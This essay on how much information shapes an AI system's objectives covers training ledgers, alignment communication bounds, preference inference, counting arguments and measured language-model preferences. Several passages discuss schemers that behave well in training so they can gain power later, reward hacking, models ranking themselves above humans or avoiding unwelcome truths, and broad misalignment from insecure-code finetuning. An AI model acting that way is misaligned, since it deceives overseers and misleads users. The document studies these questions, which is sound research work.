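Mao and colleagues stress that the ceiling does not limit how much better the chosen model can be. Choosing between a perfect candidate and a poor one takes a single bit.

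### A ledger for one experiment

The same paper documents its training in enough detail for a complete count of the information that human choices supplied. The team trained OLMo-2, an open language model with seven billion parameters, for 500 steps on computer-generated arithmetic problems. At each step, the model wrote four answers to one problem, and a program rewarded every correct answer. The instruction, about 100 characters long, told the model to solve the problem, show its reasoning, and put the answer on a marked final line.

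| Channel | Amount | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Written instruction | about 100 characters | about 100 bits |
| Rewards | 500 steps × 4 answers | 2,000 bits |
| Choice of the best run | 1 of 4 runs | 2 bits |
| Total | | about 2,100 bits |

The total is about 260 bytes, which is slightly too high because the training method compares the four answers with one another. If all four are right or all four are wrong, the rewards don't change the model. These two of the 16 possible reward patterns therefore have the same effect, which leaves 15 distinct outcomes, or 3.9 bits per step instead of four. Early in training, the real amount is far smaller. If the model answers 2.5% of problems correctly, about 90% of the groups of four contain no correct answer.

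Mao and colleagues ran this training on copies of OLMo-2 saved at different points in its pretraining, and the bits supplied made a large difference only to a copy that had already learned most of what it needed. A copy from the end of pretraining improved from 2.5% to an average of 82% on new problems. An early copy gained only 0.4 percentage points, although the upper limits on the bits supplied were the same.

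In another version, the team replaced the checking program with coin tosses and proved that these rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. The count then includes only the instruction and up to three bits for choosing the best of eight runs. The copy from the end of pretraining gained 4.3 points on average. A slightly later copy, which had also trained on selected high-quality and task-focused data, started at 13.5% and gained 26.8 points. Four of its eight runs ended between 59% and 77.5%.

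That copy's average score was about 40%, so using three bits to pick its best run would have added another 37 points. But it was the most favourable of 12 copies from this later stage. The average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to its gain of 26.8, and exceeded ten points in only three copies.

The written instruction also affected the scores. The team trained one copy of the model on strings of random tokens instead of arithmetic problems, again with random rewards. When the prompt kept the instruction and the labels around the question, the score in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When the prompt contained only random tokens, every recorded score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction and labels came to a hundred characters and contained no problem or answer, but they were enough to allow the improvement, presumably because they indicated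 what sort of task to practise.

Getting sums right is a much simpler standard than human values, and the experiment measures ability more than objectives. But its results show that the number of bits supplied can't alone predict how much a model's behaviour will change, because the effect also depends on what the model can already do.

### A ledger for an assistant

The tally for a commercial assistant has more entries. The amounts below are round numbers assumed for illustration. For rewards from checking programs, the tally counts only the text of those programs, for the reason given above.

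| Channel | Assumed amount | Ceiling in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | 150,000 characters | 150,000 |
| Example answers written by people | 10,000 answers of 2,000 characters | 20,000,000 |
| Checking programs | 500,000 characters | 500,000 |
| Comparisons of two answers | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Rankings of four answers | 100,000 | 460,000 |
| Choices among trained versions | 20 choices among 8 versions | 60 |
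| Total | | about 22 million |

The total for these channels is about 2.8 megabytes. Dearnaley's lowest estimate for a description of human values was 100 megabytes, about 36 times as much. If that estimate is right, these channels can't supply enough on their own, though a shorter description may be possible. The comparison therefore shows only that developers who rely on such channels also rely on what a pretrained model picked up from its training text.

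The useful amount is probably much smaller than 22 million bits. Example answers account for nine-tenths of the total, and very little of the information in an answer about, say, repairing a bicycle helps determine what an AI system should value. Most of it concerns bicycles and the writer's choice of words.

A comparison supplies less than one bit if raters make errors or their preferences are predictable. Suppose the training process can predict people's real preferences with 90% confidence, and raters record the wrong answer one time in ten. Each comparison then gives about 0.21 bits about the real preference, so a million comparisons give at most 210,000 bits. Many of those bits may concern length, layout or tone. If four-fifths do, 42,000 remain for everything else, about 4% of the ceiling in the table.

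Repetition further reduces the information that human choices supply. In *Aligning AI Agents via Information-Directed Sampling*, Jeon and Van Roy (2024) study a simple model in which a person's hidden preference for each possible action is a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely before the agent asks any questions. When the agent asks about an action, the probability of a yes equals that number. Because the preferences vary continuously, no finite number of answers can identify them fully.

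In the model, each repeated question adds less information about the hidden number than the one before. The first answer gives about 0.28 bits, a hundred answers give about 2.7 bits in total, and 10,000 give about six. The ledger would count those 10,000 answers as 10,000 bits. They do contain much more than six bits, but nearly all of that information is randomness in the individual replies.

In Jeon and Van Roy's model, each question also reduces the agent's reward by one unit, so an agent that keeps asking at a fixed rate builds up losses in proportion to time. They argue that an agent should ask when the answer is likely to improve its later actions enough to make up for that loss. For a real developer, this means a thousand questions about rare and serious conflicts may be more valuable than a million about everyday answers, although the ledger's ceiling is a thousand times higher for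 the million.

### Agreement among many people on many objectives

So far, the ledgers have treated "what people want" as one message from one source. In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2026) asks how much communication N agents, some human and some AI, need in order to agree on M objectives. Each objective, such as helpfulness, honesty or privacy, gives every possible state of a task a score between 0 and 1.

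The agents start with possibly different beliefs about which state is the actual one, then exchange messages and update those beliefs. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected scores differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ. For example, if ε is 0.01, two agents who expect an answer to score 0.90 and 0.905 for honesty agree on that objective.

Nayebi assumes agents with unlimited computing power who reason perfectly and receive every message intact. These assumptions favour agreement, so the lower bounds concern the best case. The general lower bound is of the order of

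M × N² × log(1/ε) bits.

The exact number of bits is unknown because the bound leaves out a constant factor. If we set that factor to one, 100 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01 require 100 × 100 × 6.6, or about 66,000 bits. This is about eight kilobytes, which is too little to be much of an obstacle.

The bound becomes a serious obstacle only with very many objectives or agents. Nayebi's example is a task that needs a separate objective for nearly every state of the world. A world described by 30 yes/no features has about a billion states. With a billion objectives, two agents and the same tolerance, the bound is about 28 billion bits. Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable and that people should instead agree on a small set.

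Two more bounds apply to narrower kinds of communication. They depend on ν, a measure of how far apart the agents' initial beliefs are, and D, the number of states in the smallest task. The examples below still assume 100 objectives, ten agents and a tolerance of 0.01, and add ν = 0.1 and D = 1,000.

| Communication the bound covers | Order of the bound | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Any method | MN² log(1/ε) | 66,000 bits |
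| Methods that leave beliefs no further apart than they began | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) | 67,000 bits |
| Methods that first build shared initial beliefs, with a limited effect per bit | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) | 1.1 million bits |

The last bound grows with the number of states. If each task has a billion states instead of 1,000, the bound in the example rises to about a trillion bits. This result also has the most conditions: no single bit may change the odds of any state by more than a fixed factor, the agents' initial knowledge must have a particular structure, and they must reach shared beliefs by one specified procedure. A different procedure might need fewer bits.

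Nayebi also proves that agreement is always possible and gives an upper limit on the number of messages, of the order of MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). He describes the bounds as closely matching, except for the second term. In the example, with δ also at 0.01, that term is about 10²¹. The communication required could therefore be anywhere from about a million bits to about 10²¹ messages, even for the methods in the last row.

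Real agents have limited computing power and often have to learn about one another by sampling. Nayebi constructs a case in which two agents' beliefs differ only about something that occurs with a very small probability ν, so finding the difference takes at least about 1/ν samples. If ν shrinks exponentially with the number of states, D, the number of samples needed grows on the order of e^D. With 20 states, that is about 500 million samples. He concludes from this that some reward hacking, in which a system exploits gaps in its objective, is inevitable in large state spaces. He recommends concentrating oversight on the situations where errors would be most dangerous.

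All these lower bounds are worst cases. Some objectives and initial beliefs require this much communication, but the bounds don't show that actual human values do. If 50 of 100 objectives nearly always give the same scores, settling one of them largely settles the other 49. The bounds also measure agreement rather than correctness, so a group whose members all give a harmful answer the same high score has met Nayebi's criterion.

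### Whether pretraining pays the cost

In an online discussion of these bounds, a commenter suggested that a large number of bits might be less of a problem if most alignment happened during pretraining. Even if human values are complex and fragile, developers would have to supply only the right pointer if the model could then work out nearly all of those values from its training text.

The reply was that the lower bound applies wherever the bits come from, including pretraining. A pointer is a compressed index into a large space of possibilities, and building that index means resolving the same ambiguity during pretraining.

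The commenter accepted this but pointed out that some bits are much easier to supply than others. They said that thirty trillion tokens of text amount to about 10¹⁵ bits, more than the network can store. That figure assumes over 30 bits per token. At three bits per token, the text contains about 9 × 10¹³ bits, roughly a tenth as much. This is still more than GPT-4 can store, going by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's estimate of about a trillion parameters with room for 3 × 10¹³ bits.

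The two sides were answering different questions. The reply is right about how many bits must come from somewhere, and calling the last step a pointer doesn't reduce that total. But the commenter is right that the number of bits the developers themselves must supply could be small. Even the smaller estimate of the text is about four million times the 22 million bits in the assistant's ledger, so a tiny fraction of the text would contain more bits than everything the developers wrote and rated.

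Nayebi's own formulas give the commenter some support. In the bound that grows with the number of states, D, this number appears only multiplied by ν, the initial distance between the agents' beliefs. If pretraining on human text brings a model's beliefs closer to people's, ν falls and so does that term. With a billion states, the product is 100 million when ν is 0.1, but only one when ν is one in a billion. Nobody has measured ν for a real model and the people who use it, so the size of this reduction is unknown.

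Pretraining text also contains information that favors bad objectives, because it records cruelty and deceit as well as kindness. A model that can predict all three still needs something else to determine which it will pursue.

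## What decides the part that nobody chose

Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour doesn't determine what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* for a machine that tries to learn human preferences by watching people, but their argument applies to any agent. Researchers therefore can't find the part of an AI system's objective that nobody chose by inferring the whole objective from behaviour and subtracting what the designers asked for. They need a theory of which objectives training tends to produce, or experiments that compare trained models.

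### Behaviour fits many objectives

Suppose Anna eats in a canteen that serves soup and cake. She takes soup from Monday to Thursday and cake on Friday, when the cake is beside the till. A machine that has watched her for years can predict her lunch perfectly. Now it has to work out what she wants so that it can order for her.

Armstrong and Mindermann call the rule that turns situations into actions a policy. They explain a policy with a reward function R, which gives the value the agent places on each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns R into a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and biases. A pair (p, R) fits the policy π if p(R) = π. At least five pairs fit Anna's lunches.

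| Reading | What Anna wants | How she chooses | Best order for Friday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tempted | Soup every day | Takes what she wants, unless cake is beside the till | Soup |
| Rational | Soup Monday to Thursday, cake on Friday | Takes what she wants | Cake |
| Anti-rational | Cake Monday to Thursday, soup on Friday | Takes what she wants least | Soup |
| Indifferent | Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine | Either |
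| Tempted, reversed | Cake every day | Takes what she wants least, unless cake is beside the till | Cake |

All five readings predict the same lunches, so watching Anna longer can't rule any of them out. A machine that used the anti-rational reading would order cake on Monday, although Anna has taken soup every Monday for years.

The example rests on a theorem that, for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner can output the policy regardless of the reward function. Other ambiguities in learning from behaviour are milder. Doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences, and an observer can resolve some other ambiguities by watching a perfectly rational agent in enough different environments. This method doesn't work when nobody knows how rational the agent is.

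If a helper doesn't know the reward function, then whatever it does, its loss will be at least half of the greatest possible loss under some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann use this result, which comes from Everitt and colleagues. For example, a helper might have to choose between two lunches, one worth a point and the other nothing, without knowing which is which. It can toss a coin and lose half a point on average, and no other strategy has a better worst case.

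### Whether simplicity picks the right reading

When several explanations fit equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity and argue that the rule doesn't favour the reasonable reading of a person. For Anna, the reasonable reading is presumably that she was tempted.

Any planner and reward function that fit a policy also generate it, with one extra instruction to apply the planner to the reward function, so no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. Given the policy, the rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings take only a few more instructions. The rational reading's reward function, for example, is "1 for whatever the policy does, 0 for anything else". The complexity of these three readings is therefore within a small constant of that of the simplest possible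 pair. Reversing the tempted reading adds only two minus signs, one for the planner and one for the reward function, so a reasonable account of a person and its exact opposite are almost equally simple.

The rest of the argument is a conjecture that the reasonable reading is much more complex than the simplest one. A full account of a person has to state how strong each bias is in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rational reading needs no such numbers, because it treats every choice as correct. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and people may describe their own values differently when an interviewer changes the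 order of the questions.

A published reply argues that Occam's razor may be enough, because a reasonable reading can be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate the policy. If Anna's brain really contains a desire for soup and a weakness for cake on display, the shortest program that predicts her lunches may describe those two things. The rational reading needs the list of her lunches, and the shortest way to produce that list would be to run the tempted reading first, so the rational reading would be slightly longer. The reply also claims that the original argument would count against Occam's razor in physics, where one can always replace the laws with a single "law" that lists every event in history, yet physicists still trust the razor.

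Armstrong answered that physicists want to predict events, which is like predicting Anna's lunches. Dividing her behaviour into wants and mistakes is a further task that would remain even with unlimited data and computing power. He added that the reasonable reading generates both the policy and a detailed table of biases, so it must contain more information than the policy, unless there is a simple way to derive the biases from the policy that nobody has found. The critic didn't accept this, but suspected that Occam's razor would fail for a different reason: a mature theory of the brain would probably have many components, and people would still have to debate which of them count as wants.

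The theorem about behaviour still holds after this exchange, but the claim about simplicity is less secure. Two readings of "comparable complexity" may still differ by a few bits. Under a prior that halves the probability with each extra bit, a ten-bit gap makes the simpler reading 1,024 times as probable. Which reading is simpler depends on the programming language, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that there is no settled definition of a reasonable language.

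More information would help, but only if it is the right type. Armstrong remarked that two bits are enough to exclude the rational, anti-rational and indifferent readings, but that leaves others that are almost as bad. Anyone who excluded those too would have more or less written out the right reading by hand. He and Mindermann call the necessary information normative assumptions, such as the assumption that people who regret a choice have usually made a mistake. Behaviour can't supply such an assumption, because expressing regret is itself behaviour that needs interpreting. Humans often agree about one another's mistakes, so they presumably share many of these assumptions already.

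The theorem is less troubling for an AI system's own objective than for Anna's. Two objectives that lead to the same actions in every possible situation do the same good or harm, so nobody needs to know which one the system has. But developers only see a system in training and testing, and objectives that lead to the same actions there may lead to different actions later.

### Drawing an objective at random

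The simplest model of an objective that nobody chose is a random draw. A random utility function can be drawn by filling a tape with coin tosses and running it on a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. A particular program of 20 bits comes up about once in a million draws, and one of 40 bits about once in a trillion. The model can exclude programs that never finish and objectives that no physical agent could pursue.

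If a utility function is picked at random, the complexity-of-value thesis implies that the outcome it ranks highest is almost certain to be worthless to humans. The usual example is a universe full of paperclips. If the shortest program for an acceptable objective were 1,000 bits long, picking each bit by coin toss would produce that program about once in 10³⁰¹ attempts. Nobody trains AI systems this way, so this number gives the odds before any data or human choice has had an effect.

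Even the simplicity prior depends on an arbitrary choice of universal machine. *The probability of an event under a simplicity prior* considers objectives that pass a test of similarity to human values, some of which would still be catastrophic if an AI optimised them. It shows that changing the universal machine can make the probability of catastrophe as large or as small as one likes.

In a ten-bit version of the trick, let C be a catastrophic objective that passes the test. If any of the first ten bits on the tape is a 1, the machine outputs C. If all ten are 0, it runs the rest of the tape as an ordinary universal machine would. The new machine is still universal, because it can run any program placed after ten zeros. Yet a random tape gives C at least 1,023 times out of 1,024. If we replace C with a harmless objective that passes the same test, the probability of catastrophe falls below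 0.1%. With 20 zeros, the odds are about a million to one for or against catastrophe, depending on which objective the machine is built to output.

No program becomes more than ten bits longer on the new machine. Ten bits are negligible in a description of 100 megabytes, so the choice of language has little effect on the length of very long descriptions. But ten bits can change the odds of an outcome by a factor of about 1,000, which can be enough to turn near safety into near certain disaster.

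The machine in this construction is contrived, and no ordinary programming language reserves its shortest programs for one particular objective. But excluding such machines requires a reason to prefer another. The essay suggests using a machine that matches the tendencies of real training. For example, if a type of neural network easily learns sine curves, they should have short programs. Finding such a machine is, in the essay's words, "easier said than done".

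A commenter doubts that simplicity is the right starting point. Training data affect what a system learns to value, so the learned objective may contain about as much information as the data. A prior that puts nearly all its weight on short programs would then give almost no weight to the objectives that training produces. A language model's training text contains far more bits than any estimate above for human values, so the data could support an objective that is neither simple nor random.

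### The counting argument

We can also predict the unchosen part by counting the objectives compatible with training. Joe Carlsmith, an AI safety researcher, discusses a version of this argument about schemers, AI systems that behave well in training so they can gain power and pursue other goals later. A system that behaves well without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, because passing training helps with nearly all of them. So there are "more" possible schemers, and training should produce one unless there is some reason to expect otherwise.

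The same reasoning applies to objectives in general. If a great many objectives fit the training and only a few of them are good, the system will probably end up with a bad one. Like the subtraction for the delivery vans, this reasoning works only if the objectives that fit are about equally likely.

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, test the argument on a task with a known result, in which a neural network learns to add two four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible sums, so a table that gives an arbitrary answer to every problem contains about 1.43 billion bits, or 179 megabytes. The examples settle 992 of the answers, or about 14,000 bits. Networks trained on this task do generalise to new problems, but if every table that fits the examples were equally likely, the network would solve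 a new problem only about once in 20,000 attempts.

The learning method supplied nearly all the missing bits, measured from that uniform starting point. Nobody chose the answer to each problem, but the learning method largely determined it.

Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that neural networks can represent functions that generalise badly. They rewarded image classifiers for doing poorly on examples outside the training set, and obtained networks that were almost perfect in training but scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5%. The bad networks' weights were often close to those of the good network, yet ordinary training did not produce them. Larger networks can represent more bad functions, so if every function were equally likely, we would expect larger networks to generalise worse. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually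 generalise better.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) traces the error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how the possibilities are divided up, which the paper illustrates with Bertrand's paradox. An equilateral triangle is drawn inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and a chord, a straight line between two points on the circle, is chosen at random. The problem is to find the probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle.

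- If we pick the two end points at random, the probability is 1/3.
- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord at a right angle to it, the probability is 1/2.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the probability is 1/4.

In Bertrand's paradox, the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the inscribed equilateral triangle depends on how the chord is chosen, because each method treats a different quantity as uniform. Likewise, the probability of a bad objective can differ depending on whether we count uniformly over goals, behaviours or network weights.

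### Replies to the objection

Defenders of the counting argument reply that the addition example relies on counting the wrong things. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher, argues that we should count the programs or network settings that implement each function. Suppose a computer's memory has 100 bits. A 20-bit program leaves 80 bits free, so 2⁸⁰ settings of the memory run it. A 60-bit program leaves 40 bits free, so only 2⁴⁰ settings run it. The shorter program has about a trillion times as many settings. By this count, simple functions have the advantage, and a network should learn addition rather than a random table of answers.

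On this count, defenders still expect bad objectives to dominate, because many of them are at least as simple as the intended one. A commenter on the essay compares the single goal "helpfulness" with a list of other goals that starts with "aardvark" and "abacus" and continues through the dictionary. Another commenter asks what counting the goals adds once every goal has a weight. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, that is strong evidence that its true chance of heads is near 60%, even though nearly all the possible values are not close to 60%.

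Critics also doubt that results about programs on a tape apply to neural networks, where the probabilities depend on the distribution of starting weights and on how training changes them. Belrose and Pope mention the known tendency of networks to learn functions whose output changes little when the input changes slightly. This would count against scheming, because a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply at a subtle sign that nobody is testing it any more.

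A video game experiment supports both sides to some extent. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to go right instead of going for the coin. Nobody had chosen that objective, but it was hardly random, since going right had always led to the coin. When the coin appeared in random places in just a couple of per cent of the training episodes, the agent learned the intended objective, even though an enormous number of strange objectives also fitted the new episodes.

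The main question is whether such results will hold for an AI that understands its situation. The agent in the game can't work out that it is in training. An AI that can, and that cares about the long term, may give the right answers whatever its goal, because failing would prevent it from pursuing that goal later. If every goal leads to identical behaviour in training, the training examples carry zero bits about which goal the system has, and moving the coin doesn't help. One commenter grants that current language models may not fit this description. Keeping up a deception also takes extra computation, so if training favours fast methods, there is some reason to expect honesty.

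Belrose and Pope also reject the question's premise that an AI has goals that can be counted separately from its behaviour. They think a network learns many habits that depend on context, and that a "goal" is only a convenient summary of the resulting behaviour. For example, evolution produced frogs that snap at flies, and Belrose and Pope see no further fact about whether a frog is after flies or small black dots. They therefore think one should predict an AI's behaviour from the behaviour in its training data. They concede that this leaves open which of several conflicting patterns in the data will prevail in an unfamiliar situation.

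The addition example shows that we can't treat all behaviours as equally likely. It doesn't show which objectives real training favours, so it can't show that bad ones are unlikely either. The essay's figure of perhaps 0.1% for scheming that nobody intended is a judgement rather than a calculation.

In the discussion of *counting arguments in ai safety*, a defender of these arguments says that friendly systems would be a tiny fraction of possible systems under almost any measure without friendliness built into it. The post's author replies that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs readily because they are useful. Nobody knows how hard it is to set up a training process that favours harmless systems in the same way. Even the defender says that almost all the work is in finding out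 how training changes the probabilities.

### Preferences measured in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for objectives in 23 finished language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They repeatedly showed each model two outcomes and asked which it would prefer, swapping the order to cancel out any bias toward the first option.

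They then fitted a utility function to the choices. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(x ≻ y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. The better this formula predicts the choices, the closer the model comes to behaving as if it had a single utility function.

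In one test, Mazeika and colleagues looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No utility function can produce a cycle. If a model chose its preference in each pair at random, a quarter of all triples would form cycles. In the largest models, fewer than 1% did. Larger models also gave more decisive answers. The researchers conclude that language models develop value systems as they get larger. They also report some values that developers presumably did not want. In some cases, for example, models valued themselves above humans.

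A full ranking of 500 outcomes contains log₂(500!) ≈ 3,770 bits. Developers are unlikely to have written a rule about parrots, for example, so much of that ranking must have come from somewhere else. The lack of cycles shows that the unchosen part has a structure, but not where it came from, because a model given a random ranking that it then followed consistently would also have no cycles. Finding the origin requires comparing models.

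Critics question how much such rankings mean, because the choices were hypothetical and had no consequences for the model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether measured utilities affect behaviour instead of assuming that they do, and cites findings that models often endorse one position and act on another.

In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested amounts of money instead of rankings. If a model judges that a person would pay $8 for a mug and $5 for a pen, it should also judge that the pen plus $3 is an even swap for the mug. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. This doesn't contradict the low rate of cycles, because a model can rank the mug above the pen every time and still give inconsistent prices. The study also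 concerns a model's estimates of a person's preferences, which may be less consistent than the model's own choices.

### Preferences that models act on

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) avoided the problem of hypothetical choices by making models do what they chose. It tested 20 models from ten providers in three experiments.

In one experiment, a model chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as converting 20 or 40 temperatures, and then did the version it chose. Some tasks were tedious, like sorting words or converting Roman numerals, and others were creative, like inventing metaphors. When tedious and creative tasks required the same amount of output, models were usually more likely to choose the short version of the tedious ones. This gap was larger in more capable models, though the trend was weaker without Google's Gemini models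 (a correlation of 0.49).

In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer, from 200 questions in ten categories. A model would typically pick a question from its favourite category over one from its least favourite 97% of the time. Nearly all models favoured questions that asked them to explain concepts and avoided those that asked for ethical judgments or product recommendations. A separate analysis of question features found odds of about six to one against models choosing a question whose honest answer would be unwelcome to the person asking.

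The third experiment used work tasks from nine sectors of the economy. Models tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work, and real estate came last.

Wang and colleagues also compared the models with each other, which provides the best evidence here on whether chance decides the models' preferences. If each model's preferences were drawn independently at random, the correlation between two models' rankings would be zero on average. For question categories, the median correlation was about 0.79, a level that two random rankings of ten items would reach less than 1% of the time. For sectors of work, the typical correlation was only 0.5 to 0.6, and several pairs had correlations near zero or slightly below.

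The models' preferences over questions therefore seem to come mostly from a systematic influence they all share, while their preferences over work tasks leave more room for chance or for differences between developers. The shared influence could be similar training text, similar methods of rewarding answers, or text written by other models. Strong models agreed more with other strong models, and weak models with other weak ones, which also suggests a systematic cause.

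The figure of 0.79 may somewhat overstate agreement about ordinary questions. The team wrote the questions in one of the ten categories, "leisure", based on what models produced when told to do whatever they liked. Nearly every model ranked this category first, which raises the correlation. That result partly follows from how the questions were made, since they invite the sort of text models already tend to write.

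Wang and colleagues call many of the preferences emergent, meaning that training objectives don't easily explain them. For example, the models avoid tedious work, which developers often reward, and work on real estate, which developers have no obvious reason to discourage. But the team didn't vary the training, so the claim rests on what developers probably intended. Developers do reward models for favoring questions where an answer can be very helpful and for avoiding harmful ones, so training could explain those preferences.

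Part of an AI system's objective can be predictable even though nobody chose it. If every model trained on internet text avoids unwelcome truths, the entropy of that part of the objective is close to zero, although no designer supplied the bits. Avoiding those truths is still wrong for a user who needs to hear bad news.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow task changes a model's behaviour in many others, is further evidence that regular influences shape the part nobody chose. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* cites Betley and colleagues (2025) as evidence that training can shift models towards misaligned behaviour. Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not warn the user. The trained model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of selected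 questions unrelated to code, while the original model gave none.

In a control experiment, the users asked for insecure code for a class on computer security, and the broad change did not appear, so the code alone did not cause it. A short piece of context determined how the model behaved far outside programming. The likely explanation is that code with hidden flaws is evidence of a malicious author, and that training strengthened the model's existing representation of such an author.

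People who write examples of bad code aren't deciding how a model should answer questions about politics or medicine. The change came from associations the model had already learned from human text. A small number of relevant bits can therefore have a large effect, as in the arithmetic experiment. About four-fifths of the answers stayed acceptable, so the new behaviour was a tendency rather than a fixed objective that the model pursued everywhere.

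### What changes with the random seed

The cleanest way to isolate the effect of chance is to train the same model several times with the same data and settings, changing only the random numbers. Comparing different companies' finished models doesn't isolate it, because those models also differ in size, data and training method.

The arithmetic experiment by Mao and colleagues comes closer, though it measures ability rather than objectives. With random rewards, half of the runs from the most favourable copy of the model improved greatly and the other half improved far less on average, so chance decided which runs did well. But it could only strengthen or weaken an ability the model had already acquired from its training text.

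Objectives might behave the same way, with the data determining which tendencies are available and the seed determining which becomes strongest. Researchers could test this by giving the choices Wang and colleagues designed to many copies of one model that differ only in their seeds. If the copies agreed much more closely than models from different companies do, most of the variation between companies' models would come from data and methods. If the copies disagreed as much as those models do, the seed alone could account for the variation.

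## Why strong selection magnifies a small error

A system with a slightly wrong objective may do good work when it chooses among ten plans and harmful work when it chooses among ten billion. The objective it selects by is a proxy for the intended one, and a plan's true value is its value by the intended objective. To see how the error matters, we can work out the true value of the proxy's top-ranked plan as the number of plans grows. As before, picking the best of 2ᵇ plans counts as *b* bits of optimisation power.

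### When two good measures disagree

Two measures can agree closely over a whole population and still disagree about which cases are the most extreme. *Why the tails come apart* (Gregory Lewis, 2014) describes this pattern. Tall people tend to be better at basketball, but the best players aren't the tallest. Tennis players with fast serves tend to win more matches, but the fastest serves on record don't belong to the best players of their time.

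One possible explanation is that more isn't always better, because a very tall player may lose agility. Lewis thinks such trade-offs are common but can't explain every example, so he offers a more general account. He imagines that wealth depends equally on intelligence and conscientiousness, which are independent and follow the bell curve of a normal distribution. Ten people are four standard deviations above average in intelligence, and about 500 are three above. (The standard deviation measures how widely values spread around their average.)

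Both groups have average conscientiousness overall, but the larger group is more likely to contain someone exceptionally conscientious. The most conscientious of ten people is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the most conscientious of 500 is about three above. Adding intelligence and conscientiousness gives 5.5 for the best of the smaller group and 6 for the best of the larger one. The richest person is therefore probably not one of the most intelligent, even though extra intelligence never makes anyone poorer in this model.

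A proxy can still be the best guide available. Lewis applies this idea to charities, where the one with the highest estimated impact probably isn't the best but remains the best bet, because nobody knows which of the others is better.

Scott Alexander extended the idea to moral views in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life* (2018), starting with surveys of happiness. Scandinavian countries rank first when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, Latin American countries when people report positive emotions, and African countries when people say how meaningful their lives are. Everyone agrees that a millionaire with a loving family is happier than a prisoner in chronic pain. People who learn the word "happy" from such clear cases may not notice that they have learned different concepts, because those concepts conflict only over cases like Finland and Costa Rica.

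Alexander thinks the same is true of moral theories. Utilitarianism and religious ethics both favour giving to charity and oppose stealing from the poor. But he suggests that, at the extreme, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious ethics would have everyone sing praises in giant cubes of semi-precious stone.

He then doubts his own metaphor. People with the strongest grip still have strong arms, but by religious standards a universe of drugged rats is an abomination, not the second-best outcome. Lewis's model produces near misses, so we need some further assumption to explain how a small error leads to a terrible result.

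### When the error is normal

Let U be an option's proxy score and V its true value, both scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If U and V are jointly normal with correlation ρ, their scatter plot forms an ellipse, and we can write

V = ρU + √(1 − ρ²) × Z,

where Z is a standard normal variable independent of U. Choosing the option with the highest U has no effect on Z, which averages zero. The expected true value of the proxy's pick is therefore ρ times its expected score.

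The best of 2²⁰ (about a million) independent draws is on average 4.87 standard deviations above the mean. If the proxy has a correlation of 0.9 with true value, the option with the highest proxy score has an expected true value of 0.9 × 4.87 ≈ 4.4, compared with 4.87 for the option with the highest true value. The table repeats the calculation for other numbers of options, with approximate chances in the last column.

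| Options | Bits of selection | True value of the best option | True value of the proxy's pick | Chance that they are the same option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 10 | 3.2 | 2.9 | over a third |
| about a million | 20 | 4.9 | 4.4 | a fifth |
| about a billion | 30 | 6.1 | 5.5 | a ninth |

As the number of options grows, the chance that both measures pick the same one falls toward zero, though slowly at this correlation. The true value of the proxy's pick keeps rising without limit. The error grows only in that the shortfall increases, from 0.3 standard deviations to 0.5 and then 0.6.

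We can also express the loss in bits. Among a million options, about six would beat one with a true value of 4.4. Picking the best of a million by the proxy is 20 bits of selection, but it achieves about 17 bits of selection by the true objective. As selection gets stronger, the share of bits kept approaches ρ², which is 81% here and would be 25% at a correlation of 0.5.

Lewis gives a similar rule but uses the wrong statistic. He writes that with an R-square of 0.5, someone four standard deviations above the mean on one measure should be two above it on the other. That holds for a correlation of 0.5, which is an R-square of 0.25.

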